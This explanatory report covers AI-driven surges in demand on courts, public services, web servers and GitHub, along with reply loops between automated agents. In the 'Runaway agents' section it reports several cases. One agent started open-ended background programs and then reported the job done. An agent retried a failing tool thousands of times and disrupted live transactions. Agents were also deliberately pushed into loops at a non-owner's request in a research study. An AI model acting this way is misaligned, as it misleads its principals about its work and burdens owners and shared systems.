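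Georgetown Law notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson's figures give this some support, since self-represented plaintiffs already filed 13.1% of cases in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, compared with 11.3% over the whole earlier period. But their share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by three points a year afterwards. There was no statistically clear jump at the release itself. One would expect a gradual acceleration as people slowly adopt a tool, but it would also fit any other cause that grew worse over those years.

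Georgetown Law's main candidate explanation for the rise in self-represented plaintiffs is household debt. It reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more borrowers fell behind on car loans and credit cards. People in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers, but that should produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell in federal court. Hardship could also lead people to sue, for example against a lender, but the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42% to 36%. Because the total number of self-represented plaintiffs rose by more than half, this still implies around 30% more waivers, so the number of poorer plaintiffs grew, but more slowly than the number of others.

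Self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, which began at the end of 2007. Georgetown Law puts the rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while Tashea puts it at nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. By Shah and Levy's counts, filings rose 52% in the two years to fiscal 2025. If hardship alone explained the recent rise, it would have had to increase filings more in two years than it did in four after the financial crisis, even by Georgetown Law's higher figure.

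The pattern across case types is weaker evidence for either side than it first appears. Georgetown Law fairly objects that the "simple" and "complex" groups also separate poorer plaintiffs from richer ones, since patent holders and investors can pay for lawyers. Social Security cases partly answer this objection, because the people who bring them are rarely rich, yet the self-represented share fell. These cases may be unusual, though, because lawyers often take them in return for a share of the back payments.

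Weaker federal enforcement is a stronger explanation for the latest year. Early in 2025 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation, and it has lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. By October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. People whom those agencies might have protected may have gone to court themselves, which could explain part of the jump in fiscal 2025, the year with the largest increase, about 10,000 cases. But the self-represented share had already climbed to 14.5% in the year ending September 2024, before these cutbacks, so they can't explain the earlier rise.

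The Stanford results show that Georgetown Law's doubts about AI detectors are well founded. But those doubts matter less here than Georgetown Law suggests, because the growth figures come from court records, not detectors. Georgetown Law also describes the 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers, but the sample included complaints filed with and without lawyers and leaned toward those filed by lawyers.

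AI is probably the main reason for the rise through 2024. The timing fits, and the growth is among plaintiffs, the people AI would help to file. It is unclear how much AI and weaker enforcement each contributed in 2025, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Companies that file in bulk

The same critique objects to treating people without lawyers as the burden on courts when a few companies file enormous numbers of debt-collection suits. The earlier calculation supports part of this, since cases with lawyers seem to produce more than half of the extra docket entries in federal court. But the federal records don't show how many of those cases came from bulk filers.

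State courts handle more than 90% of American lawsuits, but there is little evidence about how AI has affected their caseloads. Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. That increase is about 65 times the federal rise in self-represented cases. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts said that courts don't know whether AI was responsible. People writing complaints with chatbots probably didn't cause such a large increase, since only 1% of the 2023 federal complaints in Shah and Levy's sample contained AI text, and companies that already automate their filings wouldn't need chatbots.

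Debt collectors often win by default because the defendant never responds, which leaves a judge or clerk as the only person checking the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% a major defect should have blocked the judgment, in 10% the amount was too high, and in 32% the documents needed correcting first. A court under pressure can therefore keep its cases moving while its mistakes harm people who aren't there to object. In a trial with 66 law students, AI help cut errors by up to 62% on the legal requirements that took the most searching through documents.

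### Eighty-four surges in demand

Few other public bodies publish records as good as the federal courts'. Schmitz and colleagues searched more widely but in less depth, covering 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and justice, in each of 12 countries. For each area in each country, a language model with web search proposed services that AI users might be straining, 2,288 in all. Models then gathered evidence on almost all of these in up to five rounds, with another model acting as a skeptical reviewer, and a person made the final decision on each. The model tokens cost about $200.

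A service had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly make it easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Only 84 services, or 3.7%, met all three. Officials made the attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The largest group, 19 cases, concerned courts and legal services.

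This design finds examples but can't measure how common they are. It misses surges that no one has publicly linked to AI, and it includes any that officials linked to AI by mistake. Schmitz and colleagues argue that such mistakes would have had to happen independently in many countries and services. But officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog, so the mistakes may not be independent. Schmitz and colleagues coded 50 cases as involving more requests, but only 25 of all the cases come with a series of yearly figures, so at least half of those 50 rest on statements without such counts. Some of the series they plot began rising before ChatGPT.

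Most of the cases involved generated text, with people handling the remaining steps themselves. The simplest explanation is that chatbots that write well are free and familiar. Agents that work through websites came later, and Schmitz and colleagues cite tests from 2023 and 2024 in which the agents struggled with complicated logins and pages. Agents have improved a lot since then, so habit is probably a bigger obstacle now than ability. Officials also spot odd letters more easily than forms that look normal.

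The burden of each request increased in more of the cases than the number of requests did. Most senders acted in good faith. Exceptions include people in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits, and organized campaigns in the United States to challenge other people's voter registrations.

### German social courts and Australian information requests

Germany's social courts hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits, and claimants generally pay no court fee. Some of these courts say AI-generated claims are largely responsible for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. A court already using more than about 65% of its capacity couldn't keep up with that increase. Submissions also got longer, and some letters exceeded 4,000 pages, which would take about 67 hours to read at a minute a page.

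According to Schmitz and colleagues, people now contest denials more often when a lot of money is at stake because doing so has become easy, though there is no evidence that they are more likely to succeed. That fits the entry condition, since filing is easier and the chance of success appears unchanged. The court still has to process each case. The number of possible claims is limited, because people can only sue over decisions an agency has made about them. If a large share of denials already end in court, filings can't keep rising by 55% a year for long.

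Freedom of information requests have no such ceiling, since one person can ask about anything, any number of times. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for requests to federal agencies, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Schmitz and colleagues coded this as a rise in the number of requests without a rise in complexity, the less common pattern in their data. Requesters usually gain no money, so the case doesn't fit their view that financial reward makes a service vulnerable. They do mention organized groups that send requests in bulk, and a few such groups can produce a large number.

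The Australian evidence also deserves more caution than the German evidence. The government cited the wave of requests while arguing for a fee that opposition politicians attacked as undemocratic. Agencies that dislike answering requests have a reason to describe them as machine-made. Schmitz and colleagues list the fee among responses that appear effective, but elsewhere say Australia had only considered it.

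### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues think the danger is greatest in areas such as courts and tax returns, where a successful claim is worth a lot and difficulty used to keep people away. They explain their reasoning with a risk matrix of 13 factors, some for how likely a service is to be flooded and the others for how much harm that would do.

A surge in applications is more likely when agents are capable, many people can use them, the service's website is easy for an agent to operate, applying used to take a lot of effort, and applicants stand to gain a lot. The harm depends on how well the service copes and how freely the government can respond. A service can cope more easily if it collects data in a standard format and can verify who is applying. A government has less freedom to respond if the law requires individual processing, if the budget assumes that many eligible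 people won't apply, or if each successful application leads to a large payment or a court hearing.

American federal courts seem to have most of the features that make a rebound likely. Complaints used to take a lot of effort, an award can be large, nobody can cap the number of cases, and judges have to consider each one. The $405 filing fee is the main deterrent. Tax returns are a more doubtful example, because a person files only one a year. A rebound in tax filings is plausible mainly in countries where many people don't have to file and don't bother to claim a small refund.

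The matrix is a checklist built from theory and earlier surges in demand. Schmitz and colleagues haven't placed their own 84 cases in it, and they say researchers still need to test whether its factors predict anything.

### How governments have responded

Governments had explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of the cases, mostly with narrow measures or with guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sorted the more concrete responses into three kinds.

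| Response | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adding friction | 14 | Japan blocked comments on its energy plan from some internet addresses |
| Redesigning the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to verify the case numbers that people cite in court |
| Using AI tools | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates; a British tool sorts public comments by sentiment |

The redesigns were all small, and nearly all the AI tools handle one step of the work. In the Netherlands, companies had been filing objections to property tax valuations on owners' behalf. A reform stopped the companies from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, which targeted their profit and left owners free to object. German and Japanese authorities rejected consultation responses in batches.

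Schmitz and colleagues recorded what governments did, but not whether it worked. They judge the strain so far to be moderate, but higher in courts and in Dutch tax objections. They expect governments facing a sudden surge to make filing harder, because an agency can quickly introduce a fee or block a channel, while rebuilding a service takes years. They recommend preparing before a surge, since fees and in-person appointments deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

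Their counts don't show that pattern yet, since AI tools appear 21 times and friction 14. However, moderate strain leaves time to try out a tool, which a court with 55% more cases may not have.

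## Web scraping, API calls and code platforms

A web server answers requests without anyone reading them, whereas an extra lawsuit takes up a judge's time. More traffic costs the site's owner money for computers and bandwidth, and the site slows down or fails if the owner hasn't bought enough.

Agents add traffic partly because they open more pages than the people they work for. Someone shopping for a dishwasher might open five pages before choosing a model. An agent could run four searches, open the top ten results of each, and follow ten more links to check prices and reviews, for a total of 50 pages. These numbers are only illustrative. Opening another page takes a person a minute or so of attention but takes an agent's user almost no time or money, so any page that might improve the answer is worth opening. In this example, the load on websites would rise tenfold even if people asked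 no more questions than before, and twentyfold if easier answers led them to ask twice as many.

The shopper may never see any of those 50 pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, reports that human visits have fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). A site funded by advertising can therefore end up serving more pages while fewer people see its ads.

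### Training, retrieval and action

A bot is any program that requests web pages automatically. AI companies and their users use three kinds. Training crawlers copy pages for developers to train models on. Retrieval bots fetch a page when a user asks a question that the page might answer. Agents click links, fill in forms and place orders on websites.

Crawling for training data depends on how many companies are building models and how often they refresh their data. Retrieval and action depend on what users ask for, so a rebound should appear there. Cloudflare's figures for 2025 fit this. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that requests from OpenAI's retrieval bot reached as much as 16 times their January level. They followed a weekly pattern and dipped in the summer, when many students and office workers were away. Requests from OpenAI's training crawler fluctuated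 widely and ended November only slightly above their starting level. Those from Anthropic's doubled in the first half of the year, then fell back to about 10% above their starting level. Across all companies, crawling in response to users' actions rose more than fifteenfold.

Training still accounts for most of the volume. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. HUMAN Security puts training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic but finds that their share is shrinking. Both trends can be real because Cloudflare's total includes ordinary search crawlers and HUMAN's doesn't, so training can grow relative to search crawling while shrinking relative to agents.

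Mixed-purpose bots made another 36% of the crawler requests Cloudflare saw. The most important is Googlebot, which collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products. Site owners can't tell which use a visit serves, and blocking Googlebot removes their pages from Google's search results.

### Do bots outnumber people?

Several security firms now say that bots generate more web traffic than people do. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares their figures.

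| Measured by | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 57.5% in June 2026 | Bots' share of requests for web pages |
| Thales | 53% in 2026 | Bots' share of web traffic |
| HUMAN Security | Up 7,851% in a year | Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms |
| HUMAN Security | Up 597% in a year | Traffic from scrapers, which copy content from sites |

Bots make 57.5% of the page requests Cloudflare counts, but that percentage is a poor measure of how much of a site's bandwidth they use. Cloudflare counts requests for HTML, the file that contains a page's text and structure. When a person opens a page, their browser also requests images, fonts and scripts, while a simple crawler may take only the HTML. If each human visit brought 50 of these extra requests and each bot visit brought none, bots would make less than 3% of all requests. Agents that use a full browser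 load everything, so the true share is somewhere between 3% and 57.5%.

Weiss and colleagues write that agent traffic has crossed "a historic threshold for the first time", with more than half of traffic now non-human. But non-human traffic also includes search engines, marketing tools that check search rankings, and attackers. In 2025, according to Belson, AI bots made an average of 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network, not counting Googlebot, which made another 4.5%.

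June 2026 probably wasn't the first time bots made most page requests. According to Belson's review, bots unrelated to AI made about half of them at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people. People therefore made about 43%, close to their 42.5% share in June 2026. By early December 2025, the human share had risen to 47%, while bots unrelated to AI made 44%. AI bots and Googlebot made the rest, so bots still had a small majority.

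Yet Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted in March 2026 that bots wouldn't pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027. That forecast makes little sense if they had passed it long before, so the June figure probably rests on a different count. If the two counts are comparable, the bots' share hardly changed in 18 months. Otherwise, they can't show when bots passed the halfway mark, which Thales dates to 2023.

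Bot traffic can grow even if its share of all internet traffic stays the same. Cloudflare found that internet traffic excluding bots grew by 19% during 2025, so bot traffic would have had to grow about as fast to keep its share.

HUMAN reports that traffic from acting agents grew 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level, but it grew from a small base. Training crawlers make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, so acting agents account for at most 32.5%. Their traffic a year earlier was therefore at most about 0.4% of today's AI-driven total.

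All three firms sell protection against bots, and Cloudflare also sells tools for charging crawlers, so they benefit when customers worry about automated traffic. Their figures could still be accurate, and each firm sees a large amount of traffic that nobody else can measure. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, points out that no provider can see the whole web.

Detectors also mistake people for bots and bots for people. Researchers at the University of Bamberg found that detectors wrongly put "soft blocks" on 7% to 15% of real traffic. Agents that behave like people in a browser often pass as human. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, noticed an unusual rise in apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, and improved its detection. In October it reported that much of that traffic had come from bots built to evade detection, and that human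 page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier.

### Why a bot's visit can cost more than a person's

Wikimedia also published the clearest evidence on cost, in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025). Wikimedia doesn't sell bot protection, but it offers companies paid access to its data. Bots made about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

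The difference comes from caching. A site like Wikipedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, where they are cheap to serve. Requests for rarely read pages have to go to a main data center, which costs more. People mostly read the same popular pages, especially when something is in the news, while crawlers request everything, including pages that no person has opened for months.

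Suppose a site gets 10,000 page views a day and its caches answer 95% of them, so 500 reach the central server. Another 500 page views from people would add about 25 requests to that server. If a crawler instead requests 500 rarely read pages that aren't cached, total traffic also rises by 5%, but the central server's work doubles. A server that was running at 60% of its capacity would be overloaded.

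Retrieval bots may cost websites less per page than training crawlers. When a thousand people ask a chatbot about the same news story, its bot may fetch the same article a thousand times, and a cache can answer almost all of those requests. Wikimedia's figures don't separate retrieval bots from training crawlers, so we can't use them to check this.

Crawlers also use up the spare capacity that a site keeps for busy days. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people went to Wikimedia to watch a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled and filled some of Wikimedia's connections for about an hour, which slowed the site for some readers. Wikimedia prepares for such peaks, but the bandwidth it needed for images and video had already grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because bots were downloading its image collection for AI models.

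### Requests through APIs

When a company offers an API (application programming interface), an agent can request data directly instead of loading web pages. One call that returns a table of prices could replace dozens of page loads, so API use can lower the load on a company's website while raising it elsewhere.

Osmonbekov reports that agents issue 70% of the commands that the payments company Stripe provides for retrieving data through its API. At the brokerage Alpaca, agents' share of monthly API calls apparently rose from a single-digit percentage in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. If all other calls stayed constant, Alpaca's total would have risen by 30% to 41%, depending on the starting share. About a quarter of developers now design their APIs mainly for agents, and more than half name unauthorized access by agents as a security concern.

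These shares are hard to turn into costs because API calls range from quick lookups to long database searches. GitHub, the code-hosting service that curl uses, offers better evidence because it has published both its growth in activity and the accompanying failures.

### GitHub's growth

In October 2025, the code-hosting platform GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to prepare for 30 times its scale at the time. In late April, GitHub (2026) attributed the change mainly to coding agents, whose use had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

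A pull request creates far more work for GitHub than storing a few lines of text. It can trigger automatic tests, checks for conflicts with other changes, search updates, notifications and requests to several databases. GitHub warned that small inefficiencies add up at large scale, because a delay in one of these systems can spread to the others.

*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) is based on GitHub's annual report for the year to September 30, 2026. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply the total rose from roughly 108 million in March to at most 275 million in September, so agents would account for at least 55% of the growth.

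Pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent also increased, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of them probably came from agents that GitHub missed, since it describes its count of agent pull requests as a minimum. Others may have come from developers who wrote more code themselves with an AI assistant's help.

Reviewers accepted pull requests more slowly than new ones arrived. Developers merged (accepted) about 43 million a month in 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), and the number reached a peak of 90 million in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that by October the number merged had grown fourfold in a year, which would mean about 170 million a month. That is around 60% of the number opened in September, compared with more than 80% in the spring. The months don't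 match exactly, and some of September's pull requests were probably still waiting for review, so the drop may be smaller. Agents' pull requests may also take longer to check, since about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

GitHub's commit figures are harder to use. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (2025) gives 986 million commits for the year, while the 2026 report gives 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, put the monthly number at 2.9 billion in August 2026, and the company announced 7.4 billion for September at its October conference. Activity can't have more than doubled in a month and then looked normal in the annual totals, so these counts must use different definitions. Reports of growth in the September figure also differ, with Hüber, in *GitHub*,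 giving fivefold and Tom's Hardware sixfold.

Comparisons within a single count are safer. Annual commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion, or 2.7 times. Fedorov wrote in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. If commits kept doubling at that pace, they would reach ten times their starting level in about 13 months and 30 times in about 19, so even the larger plan would cover less than two years of growth. Growth this fast rarely lasts, but it had already overtaken one forecast within four months.

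Push counts show the same pattern, though less precisely. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports 17.9 billion pushes in the year to September, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

None of this evidence gives a price elasticity, because nobody has measured how much the full cost of a commit fell. Rojas reports that new projects with a configuration file for coding agents had eight times as many commits as the average new project, but GitHub itself calls this a correlation. The people who set up agents might have written the most code even without them.

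### Which outages came from load

GitHub had several serious failures during this period. Growth is a convenient explanation and more flattering to GitHub than poor engineering, so the cause of each failure matters. The table covers all five incidents from August 2026, as GitHub (2026) describes them, and three earlier ones.

| Date | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2025 | Web pages and API calls slowed or failed | Staff put a network device back into service before finishing its repair |
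| April 23, 2026 | Some merges undid earlier changes in 658 projects | Software fault |
| April 27 | Search returned no results | Overload, probably from an attack by hijacked computers |
| August 6 | Automatic testing, for almost 11 hours | Too little spare capacity |
| August 17 | Most of the site, for over seven and a half hours | Record traffic |
| August 20 | Status updates for GitHub's own coding agent, for almost 10 hours | Outage at a database provider |
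| August 26 | Automatic testing, for almost three hours | A burst of events on a database already near its limit |
| August 27 | One AI model in GitHub's coding assistant, for about two hours | Fault at the model's provider |

Ordinary traffic growth did not contribute to the October failure that GitHub (2025) describes or to the April software fault. The April search failure was an overload, but agents doing ordinary coding work probably didn't cause it.

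Load caused three of the five incidents in August and about 21 of the month's 33 hours of disruption. These incidents also affected far more people than the other two. On August 17, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of some types of code downloads, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. The August 20 incident delayed status updates for at least 54 organizations, but their tasks still finished.

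The August 6 failure shows that a small disruption can overload a system with no spare capacity. A routine update to the GitHub service that starts automatic tests briefly took some of its computers offline. The service was already running close to its limit, so the traffic that shifted to the remaining machines overwhelmed them. A year earlier, the same update might have gone unnoticed. GitHub reversed the update to rule out a fault in its contents.

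Software faults prolonged the load-related failures. On August 6, a hidden bug assigned testing machines to jobs that no longer existed, and the machines kept trying to run them. On August 17, one component failed to expand as traffic rose, and programs that repeated failed requests slowed the recovery. Fedorov called both incidents capacity failures at their core. He wrote that the growth explained the pressure but didn't excuse the outages, and that GitHub should have expanded critical components before demand exceeded their capacity.

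Expansion also caused problems. By late October, GitHub had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year. It is also moving from its own data centers to Azure, its parent company Microsoft's cloud service. After an incident on May 21, GitHub paused the move for about a month and missed a target (GitHub, 2026). Azure carried about 58% of the load by August, up from 12% in May, and GitHub expects to finish the move in 2027.

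GitHub's monthly number of incidents rose unevenly, from an average of 4 between October 2025 and March 2026 to about 7 since April. GitHub (2026) lists 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 incidents for the first six months. April had 10, and the following months had 9, 6, 8, 5 and 2. The latest *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists 8 for October.

The incident counts include ten-hour failures and minor slowdowns equally, and they depend on what GitHub chooses to report. For July 2026, CyberInsider (2026) gives 26 incidents, while GitHub's monthly report lists eight. In late April the company promised to announce small incidents as well as large ones, which may explain the gap and could also have inflated the later monthly counts. Load alone doesn't predict the number of incidents, since September had only two, even though agents opened 110 million pull requests that month.

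## Loops between automated agents

On August 17, programs slowed GitHub's recovery by repeating requests that had already failed. Traffic grew even though developers wanted no more from GitHub than before. Automated systems can add load this way whenever one program's output triggers another program or the same program again.

### The reply ratio

Let *r* be the average number of further messages that each message triggers. One original message leads to *r* replies, those lead to r² more, and so on, so the total is

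1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The total is 2 messages when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small increase in *r* has a much larger effect when *r* is close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 11% to the total, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

Statisticians use the same quantity for events that set off other events. In a Hawkes process, new events arrive at a steady background rate, and each one temporarily raises the chance of more. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) uses the term "branching ratio" for the expected number of events that one event directly triggers, and the process is stable only when that ratio is below 1. If an office receives 100 original messages a day and *r* is 0.9, it handles 1,000 a day in total, which is the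 arrival rate in the queue formula.

The ratio *r* depends on the size of the audience and how readily each member replies. If a message goes to 20 agents and each has a 5% chance of replying to the whole group, *r* is already 1. Among people, *r* falls over time as they lose interest or go to bed, but an agent stops only if it has a reason to or runs out of money or computing capacity.

### Retries

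When a request fails, the program that sent it usually tries again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers, gives an example with three layers of software between a user and an overloaded database. Each layer makes up to four attempts, and each attempt by one layer can trigger four by the layer below it, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts to reach the database.

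Retries do little harm while failures are rare. Each failure triggers one more attempt, so the failure rate acts as the reply ratio *r*. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, a click causes about 1.1 attempts on average. At 90% it causes about 10, and if every attempt fails it causes all 64. Overload makes attempts fail, so *r* rises with the load.

In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Those 100 are retried a second later, along with the next 10,100 new requests, so the server now rejects 200. The overload has doubled although new requests are arriving at the same rate. If rejecting a request takes much computing, the server may stay overloaded even after new requests fall to 9,000 a second.

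An agent can add a fourth layer of retries. If it also tries four times, the worst case in Google's example rises to 256 attempts. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that hits its user's usage limit, retries, and uses up the rest of the user's allowance on failed attempts. If the limit is the capacity of a shared server, the retries also harm everyone else using it.

### Mail auto-responders

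Email systems could get stuck in reply loops long before AI agents. If two people both turn on vacation notices and one writes to the other, the notices can answer each other indefinitely, with each message triggering exactly one reply. Engineers also worried about "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several more, which each do the same.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) is an internet standard meant to keep automatic replies from looping or multiplying. Automatic replies should carry a header that marks them as automatic, and responders should not answer any message with that header. The reply ratio between two programs that follow this rule is zero. A vacation program should also send the same notice to the same person at most once every seven days, which ends a loop even if the other program ignores the standard. Each incoming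 message should trigger a reply to only one address, so that replies can't multiply.

These rules suit vacation notices because one reply is enough. They fit AI agents less well, since two agents arranging a delivery have to answer each other several times. The header also works only if senders use it honestly, and an agent that writes in its owner's name may not mark its messages as automatic. Moore warned that senders can easily forge addresses.

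### Runaway agents and their bills

Researchers have deliberately put agents into loops. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a user who owned neither of two agents asked each to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. The agents kept going for at least nine days. Three earlier attempts to start a loop had different results. One agent checked its files for about three minutes and stopped, and a conversation between the two agents ended by itself after six minutes. In the other attempt, an agent set up two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the job was done.

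The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost about 60 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The researchers got the idea from an apparent loop that had alarmed the agents' owner so much that he shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting those agents every few messages.

Agents also fall into loops without anyone trying to cause one. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop with one AI agent as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night, drifting from business to "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same model, which may have made each more likely to go along with the other. Firmer instructions eventually solved the problem.

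The expensive cases mostly involve paid calls to other services, or many agents working at once. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent that reconciled a financial company's ledger came across a corrupted entry, the tool it used to fix the entry failed, and it kept trying. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at about $3.30 each, and disrupted live transactions.

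Two other widely repeated stories have weaker evidence. According to freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, a loop in the coding agent Claude Code cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025, and four agents ran for eleven days that autumn and cost $47,000. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the second story to one post on the blogging site Medium. A later news article added the four agents' roles, which the original post doesn't mention.

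Most such loops probably cost far less. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, called the loss of $1,000 in one weekend "pretty annoying". The owner of a runaway agent, unlike a person who files a weak claim, gets the bill and so has a reason to stop it. That reason is weaker when the loop runs on somebody else's server at little cost to the owner.

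### Measured traffic between agents

The largest public record of agents writing to agents comes from Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyzed the site's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Each post drew 7.7 direct replies on average, but the reply ratio among comments was only 0.07, far below 1, and 93.5% of comments got no reply. The deepest conversation was five replies deep, while conversations on the human site Reddit commonly go ten or more deep.

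Putting these figures into the formula gives 7.7 ÷ (1 − 0.07), or 8.3 comments per post. This has to match the actual average because both come from the same counts. Holtz didn't measure whether agents also write new posts because of comments they have read, so the calculation leaves out that possible loop. If about one comment in eight led to a new post, each post would on average produce another, and the activity would sustain itself.

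Moltbook still grew quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments by February 8, after removing posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. A few accounts produced much of the volume. In *Form Without Function* (2026), which covers a longer period, the median agent contributed four posts or comments, while the three busiest together contributed about 2.2 million. That concentration looks more like spam than a runaway conversation among agents.

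*MoltGraph* (2026) interprets activity on Moltbook differently, concluding that comments often trigger rapid activity. In one community, comments by three particular agents were followed by another agent's comment on the same post 97% of the time. But a popular post would have attracted more comments anyway, so the 97% doesn't show that the earlier comment caused the later one. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), which also studies Moltbook, is more careful, using the Hawkes process to help interpret the timing of replies without claiming that the process generated them.

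Agents on Moltbook also had no task that required an answer. Agents that negotiate or schedule would reply to nearly every message, so their reply ratio would be close to 1 until they finished.

### Contests between automated sides

When one side of a contest automates, the other side has a reason to automate too. Employers who receive 63 applications per job instead of 29, as they did on Freelancer.com, have a reason to screen them with software. If applicants can't predict why the software will reject them, they have a reason to apply more widely, and employers then receive even more applications.

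A stricter filter used to discourage applications. Suppose it cuts the chance of getting a $500 job from 15% to 1%. Under the entry condition, people should stop applying if each application costs $50, but if it costs $0.50, they should continue until the chance falls to 0.1%.

Researchers have measured parts of this contest but not the whole loop. The Freelancer.com study covered what happened once applicants could write with AI, and the experiment with AI-written job posts covered employers. Neither study shows that one side automated because the other had, so they don't establish a loop.

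Insurers' denials and patients' appeals could form a similar contest. In a made-up example, an insurer is deciding whether to deny a doubtful $500 claim. If 1% of patients appeal and half of those appeals succeed, a denial saves $497.50 on average. If chatbots raise the share who appeal to 50%, the saving falls to $375, or $360 after counting $30 of staff time per appeal. Easier appeals thus make doubtful denials less profitable, which should slow the contest.

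But the insurer can also automate its handling of appeals. If software rejects 90% of them at almost no cost, a denial again saves $475. If half of the patients who lose appeal again, the reply ratio is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and each first appeal leads to about 1.8 appeals in total. Most appeal procedures have a final stage, which keeps the chain short. The example leaves out regulators and lawsuits, which could also make careless denials expensive.

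Spam is the best-measured contest between automated systems. The load on people has stayed manageable there because filters can reject nearly everything. An insurer can't safely do the same, because a patient whose valid claim is rejected loses the treatment or the money.

### Agents that crowd alike

Agents can also overload a system without exchanging messages if they all react to the same information in the same way. The two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues tested this directly, and one added sentence sent nearly all the agents down the same road. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. In each round, 50 copies of a small GPT-5.4 model chose a road. Each agent received the rules, its own last five trips and that day's broadcast. The table gives median results from ten runs of 60 rounds for each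 broadcast.

| Daily broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes | About two-thirds switched each day |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

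With the warning, a typical split was 47 agents on one road and three on the other. Any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but they rarely did, even in runs extended to 100 rounds. The agents' stated reasons often mentioned that others would switch. Twelve groups of 20 people played a similar game and averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

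The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for Claude Haiku and Gemini models. When the GPT model could reason before answering, trips with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But greater capability didn't reliably fix the problem. With its default reasoning, the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded one road even when given only the tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

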